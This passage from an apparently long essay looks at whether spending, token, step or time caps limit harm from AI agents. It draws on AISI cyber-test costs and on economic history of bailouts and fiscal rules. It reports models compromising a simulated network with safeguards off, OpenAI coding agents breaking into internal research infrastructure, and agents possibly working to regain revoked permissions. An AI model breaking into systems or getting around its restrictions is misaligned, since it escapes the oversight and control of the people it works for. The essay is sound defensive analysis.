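If rebuilding a database would cost $200,000, an agent that can delete it could cost the company $200,500 under a $500 cap and $200,005 under a $5 cap. To prevent the deletion, the cap would have to be below the price of one step, and the agent could then do no work.

Sending a confidential file to the wrong address also costs very little, so a spending cap is unlikely to prevent it. If the cap also covers payments, a $5,000 limit would block a $40,000 payment that should have been $4,000, but it would allow a $4,000 payment to the wrong supplier.

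The accounting agent did both kinds of harm, since it also disrupted live transactions. Even a $100 cap might have stopped it too late to protect the company's records.

### Breaking into a network for $168

Some harms, such as breaking into a well-protected computer network, take a fair amount of work before any damage is done. A spending cap can prevent such a harm only if it is lower than the cost of the whole job.

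In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). Constantin (2026) gives the costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
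|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's network might therefore cost more to break into, or the attempt might fail.

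The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That would pay for 14 runs at the median cost of $168. A company could cap each researcher at a tenth of that daily spending, or $240, and the cap would still cover a run at the median cost.

Limiting how fast an agent spends wouldn't separate the two either. OpenAI's researchers ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, or very roughly $53 per hour of agent time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run spent about $11 an hour, so it would have looked like light use.

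A cap set to fit ordinary research use would have been more of an obstacle earlier in the year. According to OpenAI figures relayed by Willison (2026), the median researcher used about $50 a day in April, $150 to $165 into July and $600 in late August. A daily cap at the July median would have stopped roughly half of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, but also half of the researchers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds recent growth at about that rate, so a cap that keeps up with ordinary use soon allows much other use as well.

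The overlap is a problem mainly for agents that do open-ended work such as research and programming. An agent that sorts invoices for 50 cents each can work under a $2 cap, which is far below the roughly $50 that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run cost. These caps don't restrain outside attackers, who set their own budgets.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own coding agents broke into its internal research infrastructure. The resulting losses would not appear on a token bill. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026), OpenAI had to pause reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It also cut one class of its GPU allocation (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) by 59%.

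### Why a fixed dollar cap gets looser

The amount of work an agent can do under a fixed spending cap keeps growing. On AISI's network, the median cost of a run fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A $300 cap would have stopped the median run of the older model but allowed the median run of the newer one.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Suppose the price of a particular harmful job falls tenfold over the next two years, and that the job costs $800 today. After t months it will cost

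$800 × 10^(−t/24)

| Months from now | Cost of the job | Possible under a $100 cap? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 | No |
| 6 | $450 | No |
| 12 | $253 | No |
| 18 | $142 | No |
| 24 | $80 | Yes |

The job fits under the cap after about 22 months. To keep the cap as tight as it was at the start, the company would have to lower it to about $32 after one year and $10 after two. The agent could still do all its old jobs, because those would have become cheaper too. But employees who had started giving it bigger jobs would see the lower cap as a cut.

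Nobody knows the right rate for such a schedule. Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster for some tasks than for others, and its data end in March 2025. The AISI figures are recent but cover only one network and two models from one company. A job can also cost more if a new model needs more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

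Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one reason prices keep falling. They now trail closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to an AISI analysis described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. They are much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards. A company that moves its agents to such a model to save money, without lowering its caps, lets the agents do more before they reach the caps and may lose some safeguards as well.

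### Dollars, tokens, steps and hours

An operator could avoid the effect of falling prices by setting the cap in a unit other than money, but each alternative unit would also become outdated in its own way.

| Unit of the cap | What loosens a fixed cap over time | What the cap can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Falling prices | Cheap actions with large effects |
| Tokens | Models that do more with each token | The difference between reading and writing |
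| Steps | Models that do more in each step | Long steps, and programs that repeat an action |
| Hours | Faster models | Many agents working at once |

A token cap limits spending only loosely unless it distinguishes between types of token. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 50 million tokens cost $10 if the agent is rereading cached text, $400 if all the text is new and $2,000 if the model writes it. Rereading usually makes up most of the count. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a successful run of 153 requests. The token count per request rose to 164,000, but the model typically had to process only about 2,900 new tokens each time.

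A cap on output tokens avoids counting the same text repeatedly, but it can stop an agent before it has produced anything. In the same study, one model had a budget of 115,000 output tokens to build a simulation. It failed in 47 of 48 runs because it used up the budget before writing any of the simulation.

Step caps are common for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested caps of 15, 50 and 100 steps, the standard settings on a widely used benchmark. Doubling the number of steps can much more than double the tokens, because the agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to what the agent has to read, then after n steps it has read

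2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

The total is 240,000 tokens for 15 steps, 930,000 for 30 and 2.55 million for 50. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, found the same pattern when its message limit rose from 15 to 30 and then 50.

A time cap at least gives people a predictable moment to look at the work. However, a 24-hour cap, like the $300 cap, would have stopped the median GPT-6 Astra run on AISI's network but not the median GPT-6.2 Astra run. A time cap on each agent also doesn't stop an operator, or an agent with sub-agents, from running 50 agents at once.

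### What a low cap still prevents

Many harmful tasks take repeated attempts, and a spending cap limits how long an agent can keep trying. Suppose each attempt at something harmful costs $20 and has a 5% chance of success, independent of the other attempts. An agent with $100 can make five attempts and has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. With $1,000 it can make 50 attempts, and its chance rises to 92%. The smaller budget makes the harm about a quarter as likely, but doesn't rule it out.

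In *More compute, more capability*, AISI measured how much agents gain from a larger token budget. It estimated the longest cyber task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The strongest models could complete tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Around 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

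No model with less than 30 million tokens broke into one simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A cap of 10 million would have protected the network from every model AISI tried in that study. AISI's researchers also estimate that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long job, and billions for a week-long job. Even Nabi and colleagues' small agents, working on short programs, solved more tasks when their caps were looser.

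These results support using caps against harm, but the caps would have to be very low. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets* puts the cost of AISI's earlier runs with 50 million tokens at about $10 on average and $60 at most. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, limiting an agent to two-hour cyber tasks would take a cap of about 50 cents, enough for 2.5 million tokens and far below the $5 or $100 that a programmer might allow. That cap would also stop the agent from doing longer legitimate jobs. On software engineering tests, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved agents' performance by about 25%.

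Extra money doesn't always help an agent. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra money seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But accuracy levelled off even in the programming runs that Bai and colleagues studied.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents on improving another model through further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 percentage points. On harder problems, the agents stopped improving because they kept refining their initial strategy instead of finding a better one. A cap set above the spending level at which improvement stops prevents no harm, and raising it adds none.

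The choice of model can matter as much as the cap. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at run time to reach the same score. Giving a routine job to a weaker model may therefore limit harm more than giving it to the strongest model with a tighter cap.

A cap on each run also needs a limit on the number of runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Performance improved over the whole range, but each tenfold increase in budget helped less than the last. Past a certain point, several separate attempts improved results more than one longer run with the same total budget. An agent or employee who can start as many $5 runs as they like may therefore lose little if they can't start a $50 run.

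A cap can also give people time to notice that something is wrong. If the median GPT-6.2 Astra run spent its money evenly, a $50 cap would have stopped it after about four and a half hours, with most of the work still to do. Whoever decided whether to continue could then have checked what the agent was doing, though people who approve 97% of an agent's requests may not check. A $50 cap would have helped less against the quickest run, which finished in 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Stopping that run before it was half done would have required a cap under $25.

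### Harms that need limits on permissions

An agent's permissions determine which files, accounts and systems it can use, and what it can do with them. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, no matter how large its budget is or how far prices fall.

| Harm | Effect of a spending cap | More direct limit |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway bill | Limits it to the cap | None needed |
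| Mass messaging | Limits it if the model writes each message | A maximum number of recipients |
| Deleted database | None | No right to delete live data, and backups out of the agent's reach |
| Leaked file | None | No access to confidential files, or no way to send anything outside |
| Bad payment | Limits its size if the cap covers payments | A list of approved payees |
| Break-in to other systems | Makes it less likely if the cap is low | No connection to systems the job doesn't need |

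Some of these limits are also caps, but on something more closely tied to the harm than money is. An agent that may email at most 50 people a day can't email 100,000 in a day, however little it costs to write the program to do so. To leak a file, an agent needs both access to the file and a way to send it out, so the company can prevent the leak by blocking either one. An agent that summarises contracts could read all of them safely if it had no email account or web access and only its operator could see the summaries.

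Permissions can fail too. OpenAI's agents broke into research infrastructure in July, and an agent that gets around one restriction may try to get around others. A spending cap limits how long it can keep trying. The company in the database example should first take away the agent's permission to delete, and keep the $5 cap in case the agent repeatedly tries to regain it.

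## What makes a cap hold, and what that costs

A low cap limits how often an agent can attempt something harmful, but only if nobody pays for more attempts. The operator who has to refuse extra money is often the person who would gain by granting it. Lenders and governments had this problem long before companies ran AI agents. To make their refusals believable, they have divided money among funders who can't act alone, let states default, closed insolvent firms automatically and written limits into law. The results were mixed, and every method had drawbacks.

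### Two lenders instead of one

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a lender refinances a poor project because the second payment brings in more than it costs. Splitting the money between two lenders can remove that profit. Maskin and Xu explain that a poor project pays off only if the first lender supervises it closely. The second lender can't observe this supervision, so it has to ask for a fixed share of whatever the project returns. The first lender then gains less from supervising, so it supervises less, and the project becomes too risky for the second lender to fund.

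Suppose a poor project returns $320 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that supervising it closely enough to succeed with probability p costs $200 × p². A single lender does best by choosing a p of 80%, which gives an expected return of $256 for $128 of supervision. Even after a second payment of $100, the lender expects to be $28 better off than if it had stopped, so it makes the payment.

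If two lenders split the return equally, the first supervises only enough for a 40% chance of success. The expected return falls to $128, and the second lender won't pay $100 for a $64 share. No other split gives it more, so an entrepreneur who can work this out doesn't propose the project.

Maskin and Xu also describe a model by Huang and Xu in which two financiers deliberately hold different private information about how a project should continue. Neither can trust what the other reports, so they can't reliably pick the better plan, and closing the project may be better than choosing a plan at random. The model predicts that safer projects will more often have one investor, while risky research will have several, as venture capital projects typically do.

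Splitting the money among several funders hardens a budget only if no funder can pay alone. In a model by David Li, also covered in Maskin and Xu's survey, refinancing goes ahead if either of two parties wants it, which makes the budget softer. Suppose two managers each independently approve 45% of requests for a higher cap. An employee has about a 20% chance of getting a higher cap if both must agree, and about a 70% chance if either can approve it alone. The employee in the earlier example would launch a run she knew was poor if that chance was above 25%, so she is deterred only when both managers must agree. An employee with several AI tools on separate budgets is closer to the case where one manager's approval is enough.

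Requiring two signatures is also a weaker check than requiring two funders, because a manager who signs but doesn't pay has little reason to refuse. A company could follow the model more closely by taking half of every increase in the cap from the team's budget and half from head office's.

Chinese reforms gave local governments their own budgets, which were often too small to rescue loss-making firms. Competition between local governments may also have discouraged bailouts, because money spent on a rescue couldn't go towards the infrastructure needed to attract investors. But decentralisation doesn't reliably reduce bailouts. Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, cite studies in which it reduced support for failing firms in China and Mongolia but increased that support in Russia.

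### Congress lets the states default

For about fifty years, American states had good reason to expect the federal government to take over their debts. It did so in 1790 and again after the War of 1812, and it took on the District of Columbia's debts in 1836. Henning and Kessler (2012), in *Fiscal federalism*, describe how states then borrowed heavily for canals and other projects, expecting to repay the loans from tolls. After a financial panic in 1837 and a long recession, nine states defaulted, and four of them eventually repudiated all or part of what they owed, according to *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*.

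The indebted states asked Congress to take over their debts, citing the earlier cases. British and Dutch creditors, who held 70% of the debt that went into default, argued that the federal government had implicitly guaranteed it. Congress refused. European lenders cut off the federal government in 1842, and even the bonds of financially sound states lost value.

Henning and Kessler report that the federal government has granted only one such request since, in special circumstances. Neither the Constitution nor any law forbids a bailout. But during the 1840s and 1850s states began to adopt their own balanced-budget rules, including some states that had never defaulted, and eventually three-quarters of the states had one. The refusal may not have been the only reason, since voters and officials had also just seen what happened when canals failed to earn enough to cover their debts.

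Congress was in a good position to refuse. States with sound finances outnumbered heavily indebted ones, American banks held few of the bonds, and the states had mostly borrowed for local projects rather than a common cause such as a war. A finance department is in a similar position when one team out of twenty overspends on its own experiment, but refusing is much harder when fifteen teams overspend on work the chief executive asked for.

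### Germany pays Bremen and refuses Berlin

Germany's record is less consistent. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of two heavily indebted states, Bremen and Saarland. *Subnational Bailouts in Germany* reports that the ruling forced the federal government to pay. Bremen's finance department, Der Senator für Finanzen, puts the city-state's share of the payments at €8.5 billion between 1994 and 2004.

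Feld and von Hagen write in *Federal Republic of Germany* that Berlin sued for its own bailout in 2003. Saarland and Bremen went back to court in 2005 and 2006, soon after their bailout payments ended. Berlin owed €61 billion when the court decided its case, according to DW's *No Money for Berlin* (2006).

The Federal Constitutional Court refused Berlin a federal rescue in its *Order of 19 October 2006, 2 BvF 3/03*. Under the order, the federal government may rescue a state only as a last resort, when the state's crisis is extreme compared with other states' and threatens its ability to carry out its constitutional duties. The state must also prove that it has exhausted every other option. The court thought that Berlin's budget was merely tight and that the city could probably recover on its own.

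But federal aid continued. A constitutional provision quoted by Bremen's finance department (Die Senatorin für Finanzen, 2017) allowed five states, including Berlin, €800 million a year between them from 2011 to 2019. Bremen's share was €300 million a year, and in return it had to cut a structural deficit of about €1.25 billion to zero in ten steps. Since 2020, Bremen and Saarland have each received €400 million a year, according to a 2025 federal government bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Sanierungshilfengesetzes*). If Bremen received every instalment, its aid from 1994 to 2025 came to about €13.6 billion.

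The economist Niklas Potrafke told the German parliament in 2025 that the current payments to Bremen and Saarland create massive false incentives. The conditions attached to the aid from 2011 may have limited this problem, as the conditions on Swedish bailouts seem to have done. Still, over the past thirty years, states have received aid more often than they have been refused it.

The court's test may be more useful to a company than Germany's record. Software that shows a "continue" button when spending reaches the cap makes raising the cap the easy choice. Under a last-resort rule, the employee would have to show that she had tried a cheaper model and a smaller task, and used her remaining allowance, before asking for more money. The company could also publish its decisions so that refusals deter people who wouldn't otherwise hear about them.

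### Hungary's automatic bankruptcies

Hungary tried to take the decision away from officials. Under a law that came into force in January 1992, managers of a firm with a debt more than 90 days overdue had to file for reorganisation or liquidation. The courts received about 4,000 requests for reorganisation and 10,000 for liquidation that year. Parliament abolished the requirement in 1993.

The law was hard to evade, but its test was crude. A firm with plenty of orders had to file if it fell behind on a payment because a large customer had paid late. At first, reorganisation also required every creditor's consent, so one creditor could block a plan that would have saved a viable firm. The drawback of requiring several funders to agree is that a veto can block good rescues as well as bad ones. It is hard to say how much the law added to Hungary's recession, because the country had also lost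 many of its Soviet-bloc export markets.

Strict rules can encourage firms to fail together. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Perotti in which a government tightens bank credit and firms respond by selling goods on credit to customers who probably can't pay. Once enough firms are close to insolvency, each expects the government to rescue them all, so even firms that could have reformed put off doing so.

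The closest equivalent for an agent is software that ends a run at its cap, with no offer to continue. It relies on one number, as the Hungarian law did, and has the same weakness. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, silently enforcing a tight cap cut the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. If ten runs need data from another run, stopping that run may leave all eleven unfinished. When many runs stop in the week before a deadline, their owners can reasonably expect the company to raise every cap at once.

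A company could reduce the damage by reserving part of the budget for an orderly finish. An agent with a $100 cap might stop new work at $95 and use the last $5 to save its edits, undo half-finished changes and list what remains to be done. This would also make the refusal more believable, because the company would lose less by stopping.

### Rules about deficits and debts

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's spending, deficit or debt. More than 100 countries had at least one by 2021, according to *Do fiscal rules matter?* (Brändle and Elsener, 2024). The survey finds that governments with fiscal rules tend to have smaller deficits, lower debts and more accurate budget forecasts. Brändle and Elsener work for the Swiss finance ministry, which operates a well-known fiscal rule, but they acknowledge that economists disagree about whether the rules cause these differences.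 Careful governments are more likely to adopt rules, and any government may adopt one when it expects to comply easily.

Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?*, tried to measure how much this matters by combining 30 studies and comparing their results with their methods. Taken at face value, the studies show that rules restrain budgets. But studies that didn't allow for governments' reasons for adopting a rule tended to overstate the effect. Journal articles were also more likely than working papers to report significant restraining effects, according to a 2016 draft by Heinemann and colleagues. Once these two biases are taken into account, the evidence is too weak to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, though rules may still work.

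A company that compares its own teams will have the same difficulty. Teams that volunteer for strict caps are probably careful already, so their low spending is weak evidence that the caps work. A company with 40 teams could choose 20 at random for strict caps and compare the two groups after three months.

Historical evidence from the United States is somewhat encouraging. *Do Fiscal Constraints Prevent Default* found that outright bans on debt and hard budget constraints made towns and cities less likely to default around the financial panic of 1893.

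Brändle and Elsener say that effective rules tend to have a strong legal basis, binding enforcement and clearly defined exceptions for events outside the government's control. Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, the "debt brake", has the first two. In 2023 the constitutional court enforced the limit by stopping the government from moving unused pandemic credits into other funds. But an amendment that took effect in March 2025 lets the states together borrow 0.35% of GDP a year even in normal times. A constitutional limit is harder to change than the ordinary laws that capped American spending, but politicians can still raise it if enough of them agree.

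### Two bank rescues in March 2023

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wrote resolution rules meant to make a failing bank's shareholders and some of its bondholders bear the losses instead of the state. Two large bank failures in March 2023 tested how far governments would stick to such limits.

Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank in California were above the insured limit of $250,000. Two days after the bank failed, US authorities promised to protect every depositor in full because they feared runs on other banks. They did not protect the shareholders, and they removed the senior managers.

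A week later the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion Swiss francs of UBS's possible losses, and UBS gave up the guarantee that August without using it. Holders of about 16 billion francs of special bonds lost their whole investment, while shareholders received about 3 billion francs.

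In both cases the authorities softened part of the limit when they thought a failure might spread. Large depositors at other American banks now have some reason to expect the same protection, but shareholders and managers have less reason to expect it. Guriev similarly notes that in bailouts after 2008, chief executives were often dismissed and shareholders wiped out.

A company can also save a poor run without fully protecting the employee who launched it, by raising the cap but taking the money from her allowance for other projects. In the earlier example, she gained $30 if a poor run finished and lost $10 if it was stopped. If the lost allowance is worth $15 to her, her gain from finishing falls to $15, and she needs a 40% rather than a 25% chance that the company will raise the cap before she will launch the run. If the lost allowance is worth $30 or more, she won't launch it even if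 she is certain the company will raise the cap.

Harsher penalties may backfire. In a model by Aghion, Bolton and Fries, bank managers who expect dismissal hide bad loans by renewing them, whereas managers who expect to keep their jobs exaggerate their losses to get more money. An employee who fears for her job may likewise split a failing agent run into several small ones so that none reaches its cap.

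### Did firms do better with hard budgets?

Djankov and Murrell combined 31 analyses from 11 studies of firms in former communist countries. Firms under harder budget constraints tended to have higher sales growth or productivity. The combined test statistic was 8.44. A value above about 2 would be unlikely if harder constraints made no difference.

The relationship was clear, but after the studies allowed for other factors, the hardness of a firm's budget explained well under 1% of the variation in performance. Some individual estimates were still large. In Bulgaria, for instance, continued soft financing seems to have lowered firms' annual growth by about three percentage points. A factor can have a substantial average effect and still explain little of the variation when firms' performance varies as widely as it did in the 1990s.

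The main objection is that governments mostly rescue firms that are doing badly, so soft budgets and poor performance would occur together even if rescues did no harm. Djankov and Murrell accept that none of the studies fully solves this problem. When they gave more weight to the studies that handled it best, the overall statistic fell to 6.81. For the former Soviet group it fell from 4.17 to 2.26, which is much less convincing. Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues add that the review covered diverse early studies and combined different measures of performance into one. They call for a more rigorous treatment of causes.

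The theory is about what managers expect, but few of the studies measured that. One study in Mongolia surveyed the managers of 249 firms on how much of a sudden fall in revenue the government would make up if they might otherwise have to lay off workers. About 73% expected nothing, and 14% expected at least half. An employer could ask its staff a similar question about agent runs that reach their caps.

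Djankov and Murrell found that privatisation was the main way governments had hardened budgets. In Mongolia it reduced the estimated share of firms with soft budgets from 78% to 23%. Privatisation changes who pays for a failure, and a new owner may also have no reputation for rescuing firms.

### Five proposals for agents

Several of these methods suggest ways to harden an agent's cap. The five below are proposals, since nobody has published a test of how any of them affects spending on AI agents.

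The simplest cap that holds is a prepaid balance that doesn't refill. Like a Chinese local government with little money of its own, an employee with $200 of credit can't rescue a run that needs $300. The cap is only as strict as the process for buying more credit, so it won't hold if she can top up the balance with a company card. She may also run out of credit during her most valuable job of the month.

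A company can also give control of the cap to someone other than the person who launches the run. That someone shouldn't be the launcher's supervisor either. In Guriev's model, an official who oversees a failing state firm keeps funding it because closing it would expose his own poor supervision. The manager who promised finished programs by March has the same motive. A finance officer with a fixed budget and no part in the promise would find it easier to refuse more funding.

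The outsider would know less about the work, which may help the cap hold. Maskin and Xu describe research suggesting that new managers who take over a troubled bank may be tougher than the existing ones. The new managers know less about the bank's borrowers, so they can extract less from a refinanced firm and gain less by refinancing it. But an outsider who can't judge the work will also stop some runs that deserved more money.

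The third proposal is to schedule raises to the cap in advance. For example, a company might raise a run's $100 cap only once, by $50, if at least half of the failing tests now pass. In the earlier example, an operator who kept trusting the agent's forecasts could spend $400 on work worth $150. The schedule would limit her to $150. But employees will plan on getting the extra $50, so the schedule works like a $150 cap with a checkpoint at $100. It also gives the agent a reason to pass easy tests first.

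The fourth is a mandatory delay, such as a day between the request and the decision. The delay gives the manager time to look up how similar runs ended, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem, because the next $100 will look as worthwhile tomorrow as it does today. It also makes a poor run slightly less attractive to launch. If waiting is as bad for the employee as losing $10, her gain from a finished poor run falls from $30 to $20, and she needs a 33% chance of a raise instead of 25%. The delay also holds up people with urgent good work.

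The fifth is to review a stopped run as if it were a new project. This might help a manager who can't bear to waste the $100 already spent. It does nothing about the commitment problem. Finishing the poor run still costs another $100 and adds $140, so a sensible reviewer approves it.

The review becomes stricter when the run has to compete with other projects for a fixed sum. In a model by Berglöf and Roland, a bank refuses to refinance a poor project, even when refinancing would be profitable, if it expects to find better new ones. Likewise, in the earlier example, raising the cap required better odds once the extra money came out of the funds for new runs. A fresh review alone may change little, since most weapons programmes went ahead after facing one for a severe overrun.

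### Padding and screening

When employees can't get a cap raised later, they have good reason to ask for a higher one at the start. Suppose a job usually costs $60 but costs $180 one time in ten. If caps can be raised, an employee can set hers at $80 and occasionally ask for more. If they can't, she will want $180 for every run. The higher cap also lets a faulty agent waste more. If 5 runs in 100 get stuck in a loop, and the company would have refused to raise their caps, it loses an extra $100 on each, or $500 in total.

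Governments also find ways around rigid limits. Brändle and Elsener cite research on "creative accounting", in which governments make their figures comply without changing much else. But fiscal rules are also associated with more accurate forecasts, so padding caps isn't inevitable. A company could discourage it by comparing each team's caps with what its finished runs cost.

Hard budgets may also lead people to cut costs without trying anything new. Coricelli and Djankov's *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring* studied more than 4,000 Romanian firms from 1992 to 1995. Firms under harder budgets cut jobs, but the paper argues that more active changes required outside finance. Studies of Czech, Hungarian and Polish firms also found that hard budgets improved cost control but did not raise revenue. An employee under a strict cap may switch to a cheaper model and stop proposing ambitious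 projects.

A company can screen runs before launch instead of refusing to raise their caps later. Qian and Xu used this idea to explain why centrally planned economies were poor at innovation. In their model, as Maskin and Xu describe it, nobody knows at the start whether a project will be cheap or expensive. The innovator finds out after an early research stage, but the investors don't. She then abandons an expensive project if she expects them to refuse more money later, and carries on if she expects them to pay. A state that can't refuse therefore relies on committees and experts to reject expensive projects before they start.

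To see how much screening is worth, suppose the company has 60 good $100 runs and 40 poor ones, and a screener rejects 30 of the poor runs but also 6 of the good ones. The results depend on what happens to the poor runs that get through. In the last row, employees notice after spending $20 that a run is poor and drop it.

| What happens to poor runs | Profit without screening | Profit before screening costs | Most that screening is worth, per proposed run |
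|---|---|---|---|
| The company raises the cap | $4,000 | $4,900 | $9 |
| The company stops them at the cap | $2,400 | $4,500 | $21 |
| Employees drop them after $20 | $5,200 | $5,200 | Nothing |

If the company always raises the cap, screening is worth at most $9 per proposed run, or nine minutes of work by someone whose time costs $60 an hour. It is worth more than twice as much under a strict cap that deters nobody, because each poor run then loses $90 instead of $50. Screening is worth nothing if employees drop their poor runs early. Expecting them to do so may be optimistic when the runs are by agents, since early progress predicted success little better than chance in the runs Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

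Screening also depends on experience with similar work. Suppose a program is unfamiliar, and the screener rejects only half of the poor runs but also a quarter of the good ones. A company that raises caps would then make $3,500, $500 less than with no screening, even if the screener worked for free. Qian and Xu's model likewise predicts that screening works better on familiar work. Soviet screening worked fairly well in aerospace, where engineers already understood the physics, and badly in computing, where the science was new.

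### When a flexible cap is better

A strict cap suits repetitive work with predictable costs, such as sorting invoices, because a run that goes far over the usual price has probably gone wrong. A flexible cap is usually better for a first attempt at a new kind of job, because nobody knows what the job should cost and an overrun is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

Operators who spend their own money gain little from a cap they can't raise, although they may still want one to guard against their own optimism. If stopping the agent would do damage, as in the middle of a database migration, the company should let it continue to a safe point and then refuse further money.

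Exceptions for unexpected events need not weaken a cap much if someone other than the spender controls the money for them. Henning and Kessler stress that American states can live with strict budget rules partly because the federal government deals with recessions and failing banks. A company could likewise hold its teams to firm caps and keep a central reserve for emergencies.

Suppose each of 20 teams has a 10% chance every month of an emergency that costs $1,000. If every team pads its own budget to cover one, the company sets aside $20,000. A central reserve of $5,000 would cover all the emergencies in about 99 months out of 100 if they were unrelated. It would fall short more often if one event, such as a price rise, hit many teams at once. Someone outside the teams would have to control the reserve and apply a test like the German court's, so that a team that had spent its allowance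 on ordinary work could not claim an emergency.
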